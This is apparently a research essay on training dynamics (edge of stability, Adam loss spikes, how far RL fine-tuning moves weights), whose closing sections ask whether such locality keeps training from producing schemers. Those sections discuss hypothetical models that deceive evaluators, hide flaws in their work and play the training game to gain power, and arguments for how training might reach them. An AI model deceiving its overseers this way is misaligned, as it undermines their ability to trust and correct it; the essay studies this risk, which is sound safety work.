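| 1,024 | Linear network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic loss | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

A tenth of training is about 290 steps with batches of 1,024 and about 290,000 steps with batches of one. Late in training, a single quadratic problem can therefore predict the loss over a very long stretch, but early in training both approximations fail almost immediately.

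The learning-rate schedule seems to matter a great deal. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup, the approximations were much less stable and matched the real loss very poorly. They suspect the edge of stability is responsible. That would also explain why a quadratic can work so well late in a decaying run, because their runs left the edge as the learning rate fell, and the curvature started to grow again. This is one of the two explanations that the OLMo-2 measurements cannot rule out.

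The two studies differ on negative curvature. Meterez and colleagues found that after preconditioning, the most negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64, and considerably larger with batches of 1,024. Their directions lay almost entirely in one type of layer. They suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active, whose gradients are so small that Adam divides by a number close to zero. Cai and colleagues had removed text containing rare tokens before measuring, which may explain part of the difference.

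### The dispute over small batches

Meterez and colleagues also tested for an edge of stability and found one even with batches of a single sequence. They think noise, rather than average curvature, limits small-batch training.

A model with one weight shows how the two limits differ. Suppose one training example in a hundred has a loss with curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 0, so the average curvature is 1. The average squared error does not grow as long as η is at most the following:

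| Examples per batch | Largest stable η | Largest stable η divided by batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.0018 |
| All | 2.0 | – |

With small batches, the limit is nearly proportional to the batch size, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size is what matters. With large batches, the limit approaches the ordinary threshold of 2 and hardly depends on the batch size.

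Meterez and colleagues used this difference to identify the cause of instability. At each checkpoint they tested, they froze Adam's preconditioner and trained on the quadratic with learning rates and batch sizes from a quarter to four times those used in the run, except that they only increased the batch size when it was 1. For runs with batch sizes of 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and unstable training depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which suggests that noise caused the instability. For the run with a batch size of 1,024, it depended on the learning rate alone, as in full-batch training. Halving the learning rate made training on the quadratic stable in every case, so no run exceeded the boundary by more than a factor of two.

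Cai and colleagues changed only the learning rate. Raising it can cross either limit, so their test cannot show which one is close. That alone would not make them miss an edge, but simulations that are too short could. In the one-weight case with batches of one and η = 0.03, the common examples leave the weight unchanged and each rare one multiplies it by −2. About 60% of 50-step simulations contain no rare example, so they look stable. In 5,000 steps, the weight typically doubles in magnitude about 50 times.

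Meterez and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier workshop version of the other study, and the later version still uses 25 or 50 steps. With batches of 256 sequences, 50 steps cover about 13 million tokens, while the simulations by Meterez and colleagues could run for 300 million tokens.

The studies also define "near the edge" differently. Meterez and colleagues count a run as near the edge if it is within a factor of two of instability, and Cai and colleagues if it is within 10%. A run that would become unstable at 1.8 times its learning rate is therefore near the edge only by the first definition. Among other differences between the simulations, only Cai and colleagues include momentum.

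A noise-driven edge seems more likely than no edge, especially since batch sharpness reached 2/η at small batch sizes in the image classifiers. Repeating the simulations of Cai and colleagues at small batch sizes for many more steps would test this more directly.

### What a lasting quadratic says about locality

The quadratic results are some of the best evidence that late pretraining is local. The simplified problems use only the network's outputs and their gradients at a single checkpoint. If they predict the loss for the next tenth of training, the landscape has not changed in ways that matter much to the loss. This is a stronger kind of locality than merely using local information.

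The simplified problems are also convex, so they contain no barriers. Since training on them lowered the real loss by nearly the same amount, that progress did not require crossing a barrier. This holds even if the weights bounced around in the real run, because large steps and mini-batch noise also cause bouncing on a quadratic.

But the test compared only losses, so the real and simplified runs may have ended with different weights, and they could behave differently on particular inputs despite having the same average loss. The approximation is also worst early in training, when the loss falls fastest and the network forms most of its internal features. Its failure there does not imply that training crosses barriers, since the curvature might be changing quickly along a downhill path.

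### Why training starts with a warmup

Warmup lasted 2,000 steps for OLMo-2, 4% of the run for Cai and colleagues and 10% for Meterez and colleagues. An early form of warmup, used for image classifiers, kept the learning rate small and constant for a few passes through the data and then switched to a larger one. Linear increases came later.

Kalra and Barkeshli studied warmup in fully connected networks, ResNets and transformers, with both SGD and Adam. They found that warmup helps mainly by letting the network tolerate a higher peak learning rate. The peak rate largely determined how well the network performed, and warmup's other benefits were marginal.

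The edge of stability may explain why warmup helps. As the learning rate rises, the stability threshold falls, and self-stabilization can push the sharpness down with it. If the rate rises gradually, this can happen through a series of small instabilities, whereas a sudden jump to the peak rate might cause one large enough to make training diverge. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup in the runs of Kalra and colleagues, which fits this explanation. On this account, warmup helps by moving the weights to a flatter region where large steps are safe, rather than by keeping later steps small.

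*Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) finds that GPT-2 needs warmup because early updates are too large, partly in that they change the network's internal representations too quickly. The paper uses the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio to derive a correction that acts as an automatic warmup. It also finds that high momentum, combined with other changes to the optimizer, may be enough to train efficiently without warmup.

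### What causes loss spikes

The loss sometimes spikes during large pretraining runs. It often comes back down by itself, but sometimes it never recovers. A spike looks like a catapult, and large steps alone can cause one in the two-layer linear network. However, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists as an open problem whether spikes in large runs are catapults, brief crossings of the stability threshold or escapes from a basin. Spikes can also have causes specific to Adam or to computer arithmetic.

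One source of instability is that Adam's running average of squared gradients, ν, reacts slowly. With β₂ = 0.999, ν shrinks by only 0.1% per step when gradients are close to zero. After 1,000 such steps it is at 37% of its earlier value, and the effective step size has grown by 65%, which can carry training past the stability threshold. Once oscillations start, ν should rise and shorten the steps, but a gradient ten times its usual size shortens the next step by only about 5%. With β₂ = 0.95, the same gradient would shorten it by about 59%.

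*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) observed this sequence in an 8-layer transformer with about 10 million weights. Before each of seven spikes, ν for the embeddings and part of the attention layers shrank to 0.999 of its value at each step, as it would if the gradients had almost vanished. A measure of curvature along the gradient stayed above the stability threshold for a sustained period at all seven spikes and at no other time. A model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, also had several spikes with β₂ = 0.999, and lowering β₂ reduced them.

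Rare tokens can cause a similar problem. A token's embedding, the row of weights that represents it, gets no gradient from a batch without that token. After a long absence its ν is almost zero, so the token's next appearance can cause a very large step. Meterez and colleagues found that a single such event made nearly all their quadratic simulations diverge, so they had to leave out the most extreme 1% of sequences. Cai and colleagues used a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens for the same reason, and also removed about 6% of the sequences from their test data.

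The effect is probably milder in real training. Both studies froze ν, so it could not increase when the token came back. In RMSProp, the new gradient enters ν before the division, which limits the change in any weight to η/√(1 − β₂) per step. This limit is about 4.5η at β₂ = 0.95 and 32η at β₂ = 0.999. Adam's momentum then spreads the jump over several steps.

Rounding errors are another cause of loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies the last layer of a language model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Plain gradient descent never changes the average of the output embeddings, which produce the logits, but Adam does because it rescales each weight's update separately. Over a long run, the average logit can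 drift far from zero.

This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but much training uses a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 100 are 0.5 apart. Rounding turns logits of 100.2 and 100.4 into 100 and 100.5, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. At high learning rates, some runs looked normal for most of training, but then the loss started to climb and never recovered. In smaller models, lower precision made the failure happen earlier, while computing the last layer in 32-bit precision prevented it. The logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, so growth alone was not enough to cause the failure. We can learn little about barriers from these failures, since the computer was no longer following the intended loss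 accurately.

### How developers suppress spikes

Google's language model PaLM (2022) is the best-known early example of a training run with loss spikes. Its developers went back to a checkpoint from before each spike and skipped some of the data that followed. When developers do this, the final model's weights never pass through the spike, so the spike cannot have carried them over a barrier.

Skipping data may not remove the cause of spikes. Chen and colleagues tried it on short spikes in small models whose normalization layers had no adjustable scale. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's state only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed visible spikes but slowed learning. They conclude that the cause lies partly in the weights or the optimizer's state, not only in the data.

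Lowering the learning rate usually prevents loss spikes, but it has drawbacks. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes from which a large chemistry model did not recover without intervention. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and led to a higher final loss. The spikes came earlier with smaller batches and did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers.

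Developers therefore mostly use methods that target particular causes:

| Method | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit |
| Lower β₂ | Lets Adam shorten its steps sooner when gradients grow |
| QK-norm | Rescales the vectors that determine attention, so that attention scores cannot grow too large |
| z-loss | Adds a small penalty when the logits drift away from zero |
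| Centring the output embeddings | Removes the drift in the average logit after every step |
| Adjustable scales in normalization layers | Greatly reduced short spikes in five matched pairs of runs |
| SGD with momentum for the last layer | Avoids the drift that Adam causes there |

PaLM's developers introduced z-loss. Chen and colleagues note that the latest recipe from Marin, an open model-development project, still includes it and performs substantially worse without it. In their own experiments, z-loss, centring and SGD for the last layer all kept rounding errors from growing, but training remained stable only with SGD at the highest learning rate they tried for the rest of the network.

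### What developers publish

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one of the most fully documented large training runs. It covers six language models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The release includes the training data, code, logs and 380 checkpoints from all stages of training. The researchers also changed the architecture, partly to make training more stable.

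All the models except the smallest trained at a constant learning rate until the end of pretraining. The researchers then averaged the last few checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate. In the river-valley picture, averaging removes much of the bouncing between the walls. The learning rate then fell to a tenth of its peak during mid-training.

The constant learning rate makes these checkpoints better suited than OLMo-2's for finding the edge of stability in a large model. The threshold for preconditioned sharpness would stay nearly fixed during pretraining, so if the sharpness rose and then levelled off at that threshold, that would be strong evidence that the run had reached the edge.

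*K2-Horizon* notes that developers who publish weights rarely release the training data, the intermediate checkpoints or the decisions behind the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish even the final weights of their strongest models. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the sharpness of those models, count the spikes in their training or see how often developers went back to an earlier checkpoint.

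## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: how far the weights move

A model might become a schemer only after pretraining, so locality in the later stages of training matters too. Developers usually train the model next to predict chosen example texts, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights surprisingly little, although some of the most quoted figures partly reflect rounding.

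### Leaving the pretrained region

Kalra and colleagues extended critical sharpness to two losses to find out when fine-tuning damages what a model learned in pretraining. Let d be the update direction for the fine-tuning loss. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest learning rate at which a step along d raises the pretraining loss. The relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by that rate.

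If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the pretraining loss, a step along d changes that loss by about −η g·d + ½η² dᵀHd. As long as g·d is positive, this gives

relative critical sharpness ≈ dᵀHd / (g·d)

A high value can mean that the pretraining loss curves strongly along the update, or that the two tasks push the weights in different directions. With the curvature unchanged, the value rises about tenfold as the angle between d and g grows from 0° to 84°.

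Kalra and colleagues computed updates to the pretrained OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of mathematics and the original web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness for web text was about ten times higher than for the other tasks measured. It fell as they added web text, while the values for mathematics and general knowledge rose as the mixture approached pure web text. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, where the model could take the largest step without harming any of the tasks.

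They then trained the model on each mixture for 1 billion tokens, or 16,000 steps, at several constant learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were highest with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model out of the pretrained region. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up best when the model stayed inside that region. The best compromise was 60% web text at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to the mixture predicted from the sharpness curves. That is a good prediction from measurements at a single checkpoint, but it comes from one model and one pair of tests.

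Fine-tuning can leave the pretrained region without crossing a barrier, because it minimizes a different loss. Suppose the pretraining loss is ½x² and the fine-tuning loss is ½(x − 3)². Gradient flow on the fine-tuning loss moves x from 0 to 3, and that loss falls the whole way while the pretraining loss rises from 0 to 4.5. If the training mixture is 60% pretraining data, x stops at 1.2, where the pretraining loss is only 0.72.

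Much of the forgetting during fine-tuning may happen early. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tuned several models on a public instruction dataset and found that they forgot rapidly at first and then stabilized.

### What keeps reinforcement learning steps small

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. A reward scores each answer. The reward may come from a model trained on human preferences or from a simple check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. The policy gradient is the average of

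(R − b) ∇log π(y)

over answers y that the policy π produces, where R is the reward and b is a baseline such as the average reward.

GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the update weights each correct answer by 1.73 and each wrong one by −0.58.

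The learning rate is the most direct limit on how far the weights move. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) reports that typical implementations use 3 × 10⁻⁶ or less, with thousands of generated answers per update. When Melo and colleagues raised the learning rate and shrank the batches, GRPO's performance collapsed. Training stayed stable at the same settings once they left out the tokens they identified as risky using a simple curvature model, usually fewer than 8%, so larger steps are possible but need extra safeguards. With this change, training needed up to 30 times fewer samples than standard GRPO.

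Clipping is a second limit. GRPO compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that generated it. Once this ratio has moved a set fraction ε in the direction the reward favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Other tokens can still push the ratio further, and clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses only one update per batch, so clipping plays no part in its method.

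Even when clipping works perfectly, it limits only the change per batch. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability could grow by 20% on each batch, which would take it from 0.001 to about 0.49 in 34 batches.

A penalty on departure from a reference model does limit the total distance. It usually uses the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

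The reference is normally the model before reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, so some developers have recently dropped it when training with rewards based on simple checks. Those runs have no explicit limit on how far the model can eventually move.

### How many weights change

Even without such a limit, most weights seem to stay unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the layers.

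Most of the weights stayed unchanged because the training text resembled the model's own output. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself left about 90% of the weights unchanged. The KL penalty made little difference. In a matched pair of runs, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

But "unchanged" here meant a difference of at most 10⁻⁵ between weights stored in a 16-bit format. Neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart in this format. If Adam moves a weight by 3 × 10⁻⁶ per step, the stored value changes only after about 20 steps in the same direction. Many weights could therefore move without their stored values changing.

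Two later papers support this explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got the same performance, but with almost no weights unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that most of the effect disappeared at a higher learning rate. They also replaced the fixed tolerance with an exact comparison of 16-bit values, which lowered the unchanged share to between 36% and 92%. So reinforcement learning makes many very small changes, and saying that it leaves most of the network unchanged is misleading.

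The larger changes follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one block of layers, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When they scrambled the internal structure of some layers without changing the model's outputs, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

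Zhu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning moves the weights along directions of low curvature, which would make it less prone to the oscillations seen in pretraining. They judged that measuring curvature directly would take too much computation, so they used the most influential weights in each matrix as a stand-in. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. A fine-tuning method that targets these weights often collapsed at higher learning rates, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

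The optimizer also affects how many weights visibly change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics. Its average score was 55.8 with plain SGD and 55.6 with AdamW, but SGD visibly changed only 0.01% of the weights, while AdamW changed about 9%. Adam enlarges small gradients, which probably makes many more updates large enough to survive rounding.

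### How far the outputs move

A small change in a model's weights can alter its output probabilities a little or a lot. Zhu and colleagues show that if one update changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, the weights move by at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the smallest sensitivity of the outputs to the weights along the directions of the update. For K = 0.0001, this bound on the weight change is 0.014 if μ is 1 but 1.4 if μ is 0.0001. A tight limit on the outputs therefore still allows large weight changes in directions that hardly affect them.

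Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up objects. Reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, kept the models' earlier abilities nearly intact, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused substantial forgetting. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' outputs much less, as measured by the KL divergence from the original model on the new task.

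This divergence also predicted how much a model forgot. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives 75% and 25%. This is the closest distribution to the original that contains only correct answers, at a KL divergence of log 2.5, or 0.92. If the fine-tuning examples use only the rarer correct answer, the target of supervised fine-tuning is a distribution at a divergence of log 10, or 2.3.

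Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards of 0 or 1, but they assume that the available policies form a convex set, which is generally not true of the policies a neural network can represent. Their experiments still suggest that the source of the data is the cause. A method that trained on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from good and bad answers written by others behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

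These results show locality in behaviour, but only on average. If a model's answers shift by a KL divergence of 5 on one prompt in a thousand and stay the same on the rest, the average is 0.005.

### Is there still a fixed landscape?

Pretraining data stay the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning each update changes the model's answers and therefore the data for the next update. Both Melo and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues describe the objective as non-stationary for this reason.

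In reinforcement learning, if the prompts and the scoring rule are fixed, the expected reward is a fixed function of the weights, so it has a landscape in the usual sense. A barrier is a stretch of lower expected reward. The sample of answers from which training estimates the slope changes as the weights move.

A frozen sample can give the right slope and the wrong curvature. Let a single weight w set the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) of a correct answer, which earns a reward of 1. The true loss is −p. At p = 0.8, its slope is −0.16 and its curvature is 0.096. Now freeze a large sample of answers drawn at p = 0.8, use the average reward as the baseline, and treat the policy gradient as the gradient of a loss on that sample. This loss works out to −0.16w plus a constant. It has the same slope, but it is a straight line with no curvature at all. A researcher who measured sharpness on it would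 conclude that any learning rate was stable. (GRPO's probability ratios avoid the problem in this example, until clipping flattens the objective.)

Sometimes the landscape itself changes during training. Developers may retrain the reward model on new answers or replace the reference model in the KL penalty. In one of the tests with SGD, the tasks automatically became harder as the model improved. A stretch of low reward that blocks training at one point in such a run may later disappear without any step having jumped over it.

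Mukherjee and colleagues checked Adam's momentum for signs of a changing landscape. The cosine between the accumulated momentum and the current gradient was 0.997 during supervised fine-tuning but −0.007 during reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to shifts in the data and the landscape. Noise could also cause it, since policy gradients vary widely from sample to sample.

### Looking for the edge of stability

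The clearest measurements of sharpness in reinforcement learning come from small game-playing networks. In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) used gradient descent, with and without momentum, to train networks on simplified Atari games. They studied two methods that learn to predict future rewards.

| Method | Trained on a fixed store of recorded play | Trained on its own play |
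|---|---|---|
| DQN, with a loss that is quadratic for small errors | Sharpness rose to the stability threshold and fluctuated around it | Sharpness levelled off below the threshold |
| C51, with a cross-entropy loss | Sharpness usually stayed below the threshold | Sharpness rose far above the threshold |

DQN on recorded play behaved much like an image classifier, and full-batch runs confirmed this. The edge of stability was less clear when the network's own choices determined its data, which is the case closest to reinforcement learning of language models. Even then, DQN's loss became less stable once the sharpness levelled off. The results may not carry over to policy gradients, because both methods use the network's own predictions as part of their targets and policy gradients do not.

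No comparable measurement is known for large language models. Melo and colleagues modelled curvature only for the last layer, and Zhu and colleagues relied on their stand-in.

Reinforcement learning could run closer to Adam's stability threshold than its small learning rates suggest. Adam's usual threshold for preconditioned sharpness is 38/η, or about 13 million at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that Adam's divisors were much smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, and smaller divisors raise the preconditioned sharpness.

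The collapses at higher learning rates might mean that training had crossed a stability threshold, but they could also have started with a single bad update. Such an update can make the model produce worse answers, which then become its next training data, and this can happen at any curvature.

Critical sharpness could help distinguish between these explanations, because it requires no second derivatives. Kalra and colleagues note that the relative version of this measure also applies when one of the objectives is a reward. The main difficulty is that each trial step changes the policy, so an accurate measurement would need a new set of answers at every learning rate tested.

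## Does locality keep training from reaching schemers?

The experiments on step size and curvature measured losses and rewards, not the models' goals. The argument that locality keeps training from reaching a schemer also depends on the assumption that the models on the way to a schemer score worse than the honest models around them. Large steps weaken the argument, but this assumption is probably a bigger weakness.

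### Two versions of the argument

Ivan Vendrov set out one version in a comment on Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. She argues that the model would get the most reward by "playing the training game", working out what its evaluators will reward and producing that, even if it has to deceive them. A schemer plays the training game to gain power later, but a model could also play it because it wants reward.

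Vendrov's reasoning has five steps:

1. Gradient descent follows a nearly continuous path from a random program to a locally optimal one.
2. A model's capabilities, as tests measure them, are approximately continuous functions of its weights.
3. Before training produces a skilled manipulator, it must therefore produce an "incompetent manipulator", which can fool careless supervisors but not careful ones.
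4. Developers can arrange for the incompetent manipulator to get less reward than a random model, for example by using careful supervisors at random and staging opportunities to cheat.
5. Gradient descent will not move to a model with such a low reward, so it never learns to play the training game.

Vendrov thinks continuous paths to a straightforwardly helpful model probably exist, although training may struggle to find them. Vendrov also concedes that step 4 would take deliberate work that hardly anyone was doing at the time.

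Carlsmith discusses an obstacle that concerns goals instead of skills. Suppose a model wants gold coins, but only during the current episode, or training task. A model that wanted gold coins over all time might scheme, because performing well now could give it the freedom to collect far more coins later. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that training could produce this second model simply by dropping the time limit from the goal. Carlsmith replies that SGD cannot "hop" to a new goal. It follows gradients, which measure only how tiny changes to the weights would affect the reward, and caring very slightly about later coins may not raise the reward. Training might also have to build new machinery for long-term planning before scheming raised the reward.

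Vendrov describes a barrier, but Carlsmith's obstacle is more like a plateau. Let θ be the value the model places on a coin after the episode, compared with a coin now. Suppose playing the training game takes effort the model values at 10 coins and secures 1,000 coins after the episode. The model will play only if 1,000θ is more than 10, so raising θ from 0 to 0.009 changes neither its behaviour nor its reward. The gradient with respect to θ is zero over this range. If the model chose its actions with some randomness, the gradient would be slightly positive, but it could be too small to matter.

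To get past a barrier, training has to accept a lower reward for a while. To cross a plateau, it only has to drift.

### Routes with no barrier

Even if capabilities are continuous in the weights, training might skip the incompetent stage. Adam Jermyn pointed out in reply to Vendrov that a continuous capability can rise extremely steeply. Suppose a model's skill at manipulation is 1/(1 + e^(−1000w)), where w is a single weight. A step from w = −0.005 to w = 0.005 takes the skill from 0.7% to 99.3%.

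Jermyn expects steep slopes particularly in models with memory, because they do much of their learning between weight updates. If such a model gets 1% better at each of 500 stages of a long task, it finishes about 145 times better than it started, compared with about 390 times better if it improves by 1.2% per stage. A small change in the weights can therefore have a large effect by the end of the task. Vendrov agreed that we should not stake the future on the assumption of continuity, but would still be very surprised if one gradient step greatly increased a model's capabilities.

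A second reply, from a commenter called dsj, separates what a model can do from what it chooses to do. In dsj's scenario, a model that is trying to get reward becomes good at planning, understanding people and persuading them, all of which are useful for harmless tasks. Its planner sometimes considers deception but correctly judges that the model would probably get caught, so the model starts to deceive only once it is skilled enough.

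A small calculation shows why this removes the barrier. Suppose successful deception earns 1 extra unit of reward and a failed attempt costs 9. The table compares a model that always attempts deception with one that attempts it only when it expects to gain:

| Chance of success | Average gain, always attempts | Average gain, attempts only when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.0 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.0 | 0 |
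| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first model has to get through a long stretch of low reward, as Vendrov's argument requires. The second never loses reward to failed deception, so that penalty gives training nothing to correct. The scenario assumes that the model already wants reward, which dsj is unsure about, and that it can judge its own skill accurately. Developers could also intervene earlier if they could detect a model that considers deception and rejects it only because of the risk.

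Cotra doubts that the low-reward stretch exists even for a less careful model. Cotra argues that in nearly every complex training episode, a model could score slightly higher by thinking about the reward and being not quite forthright, such as by telling evaluators what they want to hear or hiding small flaws in its work. If so, the reward rises all the way from honesty to manipulation. Staged opportunities to cheat might expose crude manipulation but miss this slight dishonesty.

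Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that training could produce a schemer through steps that each raise the reward for reasons unrelated to scheming. A model first acquires an ambitious long-term goal because pursuing it happens to go along with good performance. Later it learns enough about its own situation to see that playing the training game would serve that goal.

Carlsmith thinks the least convincing part of this story is that the goal would turn out to be both ambitious and concerned with the time after the episode. Developers can also train against such goals before the model understands that it is in training. But they may not think of every goal that needs correcting, or know when the model begins to understand its situation. A model trained on most of the internet may be close to that understanding before fine-tuning starts. Developers who want models to carry out long projects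 may also give them long-term goals on purpose.

Traits can also spread without being useful themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a very simple policy, a table of probabilities for a finite set of actions. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

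Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, and a trait appears in 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The trait then appears in 18% of all answers. If training raises the share of correct answers to 90% and changes nothing else, the trait appears in 28%. A partial form of scheming could spread in the same way if it tended to accompany something useful.

The same experiment also supports part of the locality argument, because a trait cannot spread if none of the available actions displays it. Reinforcement learning cannot directly reward a kind of deception that the model never tries. This limit is less strict for a neural network than for a table of probabilities, since training a network on one behaviour can change others.

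### Which goals are nearby

Locality might even favour schemers if training can move gradually towards goals that earn more reward. Carlsmith considers a model that understands its situation but has a goal that does not quite earn the maximum reward. Training will then tend to move it to whichever maximum-reward goal is easiest to reach. So many long-term goals would motivate scheming that one of them may well be close, just as the nearest restaurant to a house is probably Chinese if there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles.

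Carlsmith gives two reasons why the nearest goal might still be harmless. First, earlier training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal. A model that pursues round gold things when the reward is for gold coins needs only a slight correction. The restaurant analogy also fails if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, and goals that motivate scheming may be grouped like this, because they all concern what happens after the episode. Second, a real model may have no single goal that training can swap for another. If its behaviour comes from a tangle of habits and impulses, all formed around short episodes, redirecting it all towards long-term power would take much more work than adjusting it slightly.

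Hubinger has argued that correcting a model's goal in small, local steps could make schemers more likely, and Carlsmith notes that Xu made a related argument in 2020. Suppose a model's goal produces the right behaviour on 99% of training examples. Only the remaining 1% can correct it, so progress towards the intended goal becomes very slow. Meanwhile the model keeps learning about the world, including how training works, and may begin to scheme before the correction is complete. Carlsmith is not sure why training could not correct the goal directly instead.

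### How much locality the argument needs

Vendrov's argument requires the weights to follow a nearly continuous path, which need not be the gradient flow. The average path at the edge of stability is also smooth, so step 1 still holds even though the weights do not track the flow.

The argument also doesn't need the loss to fall steadily. When an oscillation raises the loss for a few steps and then dies down, nothing suggests that an honest model has become a manipulator and then changed back. Step 5 does need confinement, and the evidence for that is incomplete. Large steps cross barriers in toy problems, but none of the experiments on realistic networks has shown a crossing where there was no way around the barrier. Even perfect confinement would be enough only if low reward blocked every route to a schemer. Carlsmith raises the possibility that SGD can "find a way" because the space has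 so many dimensions. In that case the path hardly matters, and training ends up with whichever kind of model it favours overall.

Carlsmith's plateau depends only on the gradient using local information, which it does at any learning rate. This limits what the gradient can steer towards, but the weights can still end up elsewhere because of noise, oscillation and momentum, or as a side effect of learning something else.

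### The case that large steps weaken the argument

The proofs of confinement cover gradient flow and short steps, and practical pretraining often uses neither. The loss can rise for several steps without training reversing them, momentum can carry the parameters toward higher loss, and the guarantee for gradient descent's central flow does not automatically apply to Adam. A training step therefore does not have to improve the model.

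Large steps matter most if Jermyn is right about steep slopes, because a steeper slope makes the barrier thinner. In the example with skill 1/(1 + e^(−1000w)), skill rises from 1% to 99% as the weight moves about 0.009. A single step of 0.01 can clear this stretch. Plain steps of 0.001 would spend about nine steps inside it, but once momentum of 0.9 has fully built up, one step could clear it. Training would then produce a competent manipulator without ever having evaluated an incompetent one.

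The plateau version has another weakness. Self-stabilization can push the weights along a level valley floor, so large steps can move a model through a range of goals that all earn the same reward. If the curvature happened to decrease toward longer-term goals, training would drift toward them even though no single step improved the model's performance.

### The case that they change little

Most of the extra movement from large steps does not seem to take a network anywhere new. Song and colleagues removed the few sharpest directions from each update without slowing training, and where the central flow is accurate, the oscillations average out. So a spike in the loss is weak evidence about whether the model has passed through a bad stage.

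Individual steps are also short compared with what building a schemer would probably require. A model without a long-term goal would need to acquire one, learn how training works, and connect the two so that the goal produced good behaviour. Unless most of these parts developed for other reasons, training would have to make many coordinated changes, and momentum fades too quickly to help. Steps are especially short in reinforcement learning, where many people expect scheming to appear. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Adam would need 8,000 steps to move a weight by 0.024, even if every step moved it by the full learning rate in the same direction.

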